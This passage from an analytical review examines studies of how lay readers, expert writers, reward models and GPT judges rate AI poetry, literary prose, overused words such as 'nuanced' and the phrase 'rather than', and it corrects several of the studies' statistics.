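Language models also use metaphors, rhetorical contrasts and literary words, none of which is jargon. Such ornate wording draws attention to itself, but it isn't always needless, and it may be central to a poem. Several groups have tested how people and automated judges respond to it, but they nearly always asked which text was better, so we learn little from their results about how intelligent the writer seems.

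### AI poems and famous poets

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, compared real poems with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, an early model that OpenAI has since replaced. They asked it for short poems "in the style of" ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five it produced for each. In one experiment, 1,634 Americans guessed whether poems were human or AI-generated. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

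In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, using scales from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the AI poems 1.05 points higher than the human ones for overall quality. All five AI poems also scored above all five human ones. If the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 252.

However, Porter and Machery used only one poem for each poet, either a real one or an imitation, so some of the difference could be due to which poets wrote the real poems.

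Porter and Machery think that people preferred the AI poems because these were easier to understand. A reader can see at once that the imitation of Byron is about a beautiful, sad woman. T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", one of the real poems, satirises a newspaper that no longer exists and mentions a 17th-century French moralist. When people in the first experiment explained their guesses, they said 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, and 29 times that an AI poem didn't. Most of them read poetry no more than a few times a year.

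This explanation is plausible, but Porter and Machery didn't ask readers how hard each poem was to follow, and didn't vary the difficulty of any poem. Rhyme may have helped ChatGPT because it is easy to recognise, according to an essay in Literary Hub. In the full set of 100 poems, 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones. The largest gap in the ratings was for rhythm, which fits the rhyme explanation at least as well as the one about meaning.

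According to the same essay, the experiment sounds more like a study of communication preferences than of poetry. That may be a fair criticism of the experiment as literary research, but communication preferences are what matter for most AI answers.

The AI poems also show that ornate wording can be easy to read. In one poem quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, the speaker is "a ship without a sail" and hears voices that "haunt me like a dream". These figures of speech use short, common words, and most readers will have seen similar ones before. The computer scientist Ernest Davis titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). He may be right, but people who seldom read poetry can still enjoy a banal poem.

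Originality was the only quality on which the AI poems had no clear advantage (0.06 points). Ratings of different qualities were closely correlated, so a reader who liked a poem tended to rate it highly on everything. Originality didn't rise with the rest, which suggests that readers noticed how conventional the AI poems were. They still liked them more and even rated them as more profound, the opposite of what we would expect from readers who take difficulty as a sign of depth.

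In Porter and Machery's study, people who were told that AI had written the poems gave them lower ratings than people who were told that a human had. The difference was 0.81 points for overall quality. This bias should matter less when a rater compares two AI answers, because it applies to both.

### Literary prose in front of experts and lay readers

Expert readers can judge differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and details of the passage's content.

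The 28 writers and 516 college-educated people from the US and UK then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI-generated, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Some readers chose the better-written passage. Others also saw the author's original passage and chose which of the two better captured its style. In a second version of the test, the researchers first trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each author, for 30 of the authors.

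The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage.

| AI passage and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions only, closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Trained on the author, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Trained on the author, closer in style | 74% | 80% |

The upper two rows come from odds ratios, which are how Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly present their results. Their odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are. For the trained writers' judgments of quality, the ratio was 0.13, and the paper describes ratios like this as six- to eight-fold preferences for the human passages. But this ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, and in a two-way choice each of these is the inverse of the other. If *p* is the share of choices that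 went to AI,

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p)) / ((1 − p) / p) = (p / (1 − p))²

and therefore

p = √(odds ratio) / (1 + √(odds ratio)) = 0.36 / 1.36 = 0.27.

The writers preferred the human passages by a little under three to one. The formula that gives this ratio also reproduces the shares the researchers report for the specially trained models, so it seems to be the right way to read their figures.

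The general readers' 57% also reflects little shared taste. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their judgments of quality scored 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the writers. A reward model trained on such labels would learn a weak average preference that matches the tastes of few individual readers.

The writers had a stake in the result, since they came from the same programmes as the people whose work they were judging. Shared training could have made them favour a style they had been taught. But they chose the AI passages slightly more often than the human ones once GPT-4o had been trained on the author's books, so they weren't simply favouring that style.

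Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to find out what the writers disliked about the first set of AI passages. The more confident an AI detector was that a passage came from a model, the less often the writers chose it. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of this relationship, and the three stylistic features they tested, including this one, together accounted for about a quarter. As with Oppenheimer's ratings of difficulty, nobody randomly assigned the clichés.

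General readers didn't penalise passages that the detector recognised as AI-written, but they seem to have tolerated AI's clichés and other habits more than they enjoyed them. They preferred the AI passages by a wider margin when the model had been trained on the author's work and wrote with fewer of its usual quirks. However, those passages also came only from GPT-4o and covered only 30 of the 50 authors.

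Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. The quiz-takers were self-selected, but the figure is close to the general readers' 57%.

None of these results isolates the effect of ornate wording. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research that found clichés, purple prose and unnecessary exposition in AI fiction, but in their own experiment every feature of the prose could vary at once. The three models are also several generations old, so trained writers might judge newer ones more favorably.

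### Nonsense in front of language-model judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers, and these models can favor writing that few people like. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, first tested this in 2025. He started with a plain passage in which a man walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

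According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP news agency report, the models consistently rated the nonsense higher. They gave a high rating to one extreme version that includes the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". (The eschaton is the end of the world in Christian theology.) Turning on the models' reasoning features didn't prevent this. Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower a model's evaluation of it.

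Heilig's later tests covered models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, which was new in March 2026, so the preference persisted through several updates. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, which may behave differently.

Repeating the test on a newer model would require new phrases. After Heilig published details of his first experiment, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them, but it could also have learned them from web pages about his work. Either way, a low score for a well-known nonsense phrase wouldn't show that the model had stopped giving other nonsense high scores.

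The Star gives no scores, so we can't tell how strong the preference was. The plain text is also a weak comparison, because its three flat sentences about a man in the rain have little literary quality. A model could reasonably give them 3 out of 10 and still score the nonsense far too high. A fairer test would include a good plain paragraph and a good ornate one, to show whether the model prefers decoration even over skilled plain prose.

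Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved, told AFP he wasn't sure that people are so different. Some people find depth in empty sentences, although the students who compared these sentences with real inspirational quotes rated the quotes about a point higher. Nobody seems to have asked people to rate Heilig's versions, which would be the obvious way to test Shevlin's view.

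### Words that models overuse

Most needlessly ornate wording in AI answers is much milder than Heilig's nonsense. For example, chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". To test whether the people who label preference data could be responsible, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, checked whether people prefer texts that contain more of these words.

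They first had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. One was the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the other was the version that Meta had further trained to follow instructions and match people's preferences. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the other's. "Underscore", as a verb, rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Juzek and Ward gave each word a score based on its increase:

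score = (percentage increase) / 1000

"Nuanced" rose by about 8,343%, so it scores 8.3. A text's score is the sum over its words.

Next they had the further-trained Llama write up to 500 short abstracts from each of 50 lists of keywords. They discarded any that contained "delve" or another notorious AI word. For each list they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

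AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. They excluded nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent. The choices came from only 213 people and 30 pairs, so a few unusual pairs could tip the balance. A second analysis allowed for this, and there they report an average of 0.524 with *z* = 33.2. That *z* tests whether the average differs from zero, which nobody doubted. The question is whether it differs from 0.5. The implied standard error is 0.524 / 33.2 = 0.0158, which gives

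z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 = 1.5

and a p-value of about 0.13. The preference may be real, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

When the high-scoring abstract in a pair contained the word "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The pairs with "nuanced" also had the largest gaps in score, so any preference for overused words should have been strongest there. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have become conspicuous, as "delve" has. They noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and it rests on about eight pairs.

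If people dislike the word "nuanced", their choices can't explain why the further-trained Llama used it about 85 times as often as the base model. Instruction training, or preference data from people with different tastes, could have contributed.

People did seem to favour some words, and Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Students who use a thesaurus hope for a similar effect. But the raters only said which abstract they preferred, and Llama wrote each abstract separately, so the two in a pair could differ in more than vocabulary.

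### A phrase that pleases once

Raters see one or two answers at a time, so they may reward a flourish that would irritate them if they saw it all day. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied this with the phrase "rather than". The words are plain, but the phrase can decorate a claim by rejecting an alternative nobody had proposed, as in "We use careful measurement rather than guesswork" (an invented example).

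The phrase appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in papers on language technology from 2019 and 0.99 times in similar papers from 2026. When GPT-6-sol wrote whole papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers, it used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals.

Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for a cause in four public sets of preference data, two of them judged by people. When two answers were equally long and only one contained "rather than", people chose that one 58% of the time in one set and 55% in the other (odds of 1.37 to 1 and 1.24 to 1). GPT-4o, which judged the third set, very slightly favored answers with the phrase, and GPT-4, which judged the fourth, showed no preference.

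These figures have the same weakness as the ones for jargon in ordinary preference data. An answer that weighs one option against another may simply be more thoughtful, and raters may have chosen it for that. So Zamaraeva and colleagues also tested the phrase on its own. They took 424 sentences from research papers and gave four reward models three versions of each:

1. the original sentence
2. the sentence without its "rather than" clause
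3. the sentence with another clause of the same length, containing no contrast, in its place

The reward models scored the original above the shortened version for 76% to 89% of the sentences, depending on the model. Much of this difference was due to the extra text, because adding the replacement clause also raised the score. But the original still scored higher than the replacement in 67% to 71% of cases. That could be due to the original clause's content rather than the contrast, since each sentence had only one replacement and the original clause may have suited its sentence better.

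To find out how readers feel about the phrase, two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which paper each came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, compared with 1.6% of the 2019 uses. The other found 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying and none of the 2019 uses. Both had expected the newer uses to annoy them more. Of the 116 uses from 2026 papers that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both.

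A low rate of annoyance per use can still spoil a long text. If each use annoys a reader with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a text with *k* uses contains at least one annoying one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* = 0.115, the chance that at least one use annoys a reader is 11.5% for a single use and 62% for eight, the average number in a 2026 paper. Many papers have fewer, and Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of papers contain a use that would annoy the first reader and 42% contain one that would annoy the second. A rater who sees one short answer will usually see the phrase at most once, so the rater's label can't reflect the effect of reading many such answers.

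In the calculation, the eighth use of the phrase is no more annoying than the first, and more uses only give readers more chances to be annoyed. This doesn't mean that readers tire of the phrase. One of the two readers felt that it became more irritating with exposure, but this reader's rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat throughout. To test for fatigue, researchers would have to vary how many uses people read before the one they judge.

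It is also uncertain whether preference training caused the habit. The phrase was rare in every released training stage of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, and no more common after preference training than before. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from the private preference data of commercial models, which outsiders can't check.

### Plain wording and typical wording

People who complain about AI prose sometimes call it flowery and sometimes call it predictable, and these are separate complaints. Typical wording is wording that a language model finds probable. A model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the log-probability of a text is the sum over its words:

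log p(text) = Σ log p(word | earlier words)

This formula does not measure how long, rare or decorative a word is. The invented sentences below show that plain wording can be unusual and ornate wording can be typical.

| | Typical | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The rain fell all night. | The rain had a key to our house. |
| Ornate | Hope bloomed like a flower in her heart. | Hope, that brass hinge, sweated in her heart. |

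The plain sentence about the key contains only short, common words, but few models would predict it. The sentence about the flower is ornate but clichéd. If raters dislike ornate wording, they should reject both sentences in the bottom row. If they dislike unusual wording, they should reject both in the right-hand column.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, estimated that raters favour text to which a base model assigns high probability. This would fit people's general preference for things that are easy to process. But probable text also tends to be grammatical and relevant to the question, so an estimate of raters' taste for typical wording is reliable only to the extent that it controls for the quality of the answers.

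A taste like this could make a language model more predictable than the text it learned from. Suppose that the reward for an answer is its quality plus α times its log-probability, where α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Using the base model as the reference, the formula for the best possible policy becomes

policy ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

where β again sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the base model thinks one phrase is three times as likely as another that is just as good, and α equals β, the trained model will prefer the first by nine to one. If α is twice β, it will prefer it by 27 to one. The rarer phrase almost disappears even though nobody judged it worse.

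Which wording counts as typical also depends on the model used to predict it. "Nuanced" is typical of the further-trained Llama that Juzek and Ward studied but very unusual for its base version. If raters do favour the words that chatbots overuse, they favour some words to which a base model assigns low probability. Raters could have a small preference for particular words and still generally prefer probable text, but the two preferences would have opposite effects on a model's wording.

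Heilig's GPT judges seem not to have favoured typical text, at least when rating literary quality. An image such as a pooling eschaton is both ornate and very improbable. The lay readers of poetry, by contrast, favoured poems that were ornate in places and probably quite typical. So we can't use results on ornate wording to draw conclusions about unusual wording, or use people's tastes to predict an automated judge's.

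### From rating a writer to choosing an answer

In most experiments on perceived intelligence, people judged a stranger after reading one text. Raters of AI answers have a different task, so the older results apply only partly to them.

A rater who knows that both answers come from a language model has less reason to ask whether the writer is showing off. One of Flammer's judges thought that legalese read like someone trying to sound like an attorney, but a chatbot's answer has no human author to judge in this way. Raters may still find the answer pretentious or tiring, but a low opinion of its author is less likely to make them reject it.

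Raters also see both answers at once, so they should judge needless ornament more harshly than people who read a single text, as Oppenheimer's students did. They might judge an apt rare word more favorably if the other answer uses a clumsy phrase to say the same thing.

Correctness usually matters most. In Nvidia's ratings, correctness alone predicted helpfulness almost as well as it did combined with the raters' other scores. Suppose, for illustration, that being correct raises an answer's reward by 2 and a needless flourish lowers it by 0.2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a correct answer beats a wrong one 88% of the time, or 86% if the correct answer has the flourish. If both answers are correct and one has the flourish, the plain one wins 55% of the time, compared with 50% if neither has it. The flourish therefore changes the win rate about twice as much when both answers are correct.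 As models improve, more pairs will presumably contain two correct answers, and style may then decide more of the labels.

Raters can't always tell which answer is correct. Someone who doesn't know the subject may take sophisticated wording as evidence that an answer is right, and then sincerely report having put correctness first. Perceived intelligence could therefore affect the choice even though nobody asked about it. Researchers could test this by showing raters plain and ornate versions of both right and wrong answers, and having them judge each answer's correctness and the intelligence behind it separately.

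The direct evidence on needless ornament comes from automated judges. The reward models in Zamaraeva and colleagues' test favoured one rhetorical contrast, though not every use of it was needless, and Heilig's GPT judges favoured nonsense. The evidence about people is indirect. In ordinary preference data, they chose answers containing "rather than" slightly more often, but when two versions differed in little besides jargon, they usually rejected the one with more of it. Nobody seems to have run the same test with metaphors or literary words.

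There is no direct evidence on how raters judge apt rare words. "Petrichor" is the exact word for the smell of rain on dry ground and saves writing out the phrase, but some readers will have to look it up. People in Bradac's experiments generally rated speakers with a more varied vocabulary as more competent, which is indirect evidence that such a word could impress. If raters prefer typical text, that would count against it. The jargon pairs can't settle the question because they include both necessary and needless terms.

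There is no direct evidence about how raters treat original ideas. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the human writers and the models the same content to work from, so their readers compared prose more than ideas. The poetry readers rated originality, but they rated whole poems that differed in every other way too. The estimate by Zhang and colleagues indirectly suggests that original ideas may be at a disadvantage, because an unexpected idea makes the words that express it less probable, even when they are plain. But an original idea can also make an answer more useful, which raters may reward. To separate the two effects, a study would need to have raters compare equally plain and correct answers to an open-ended question, one with a familiar idea and one with a new one.
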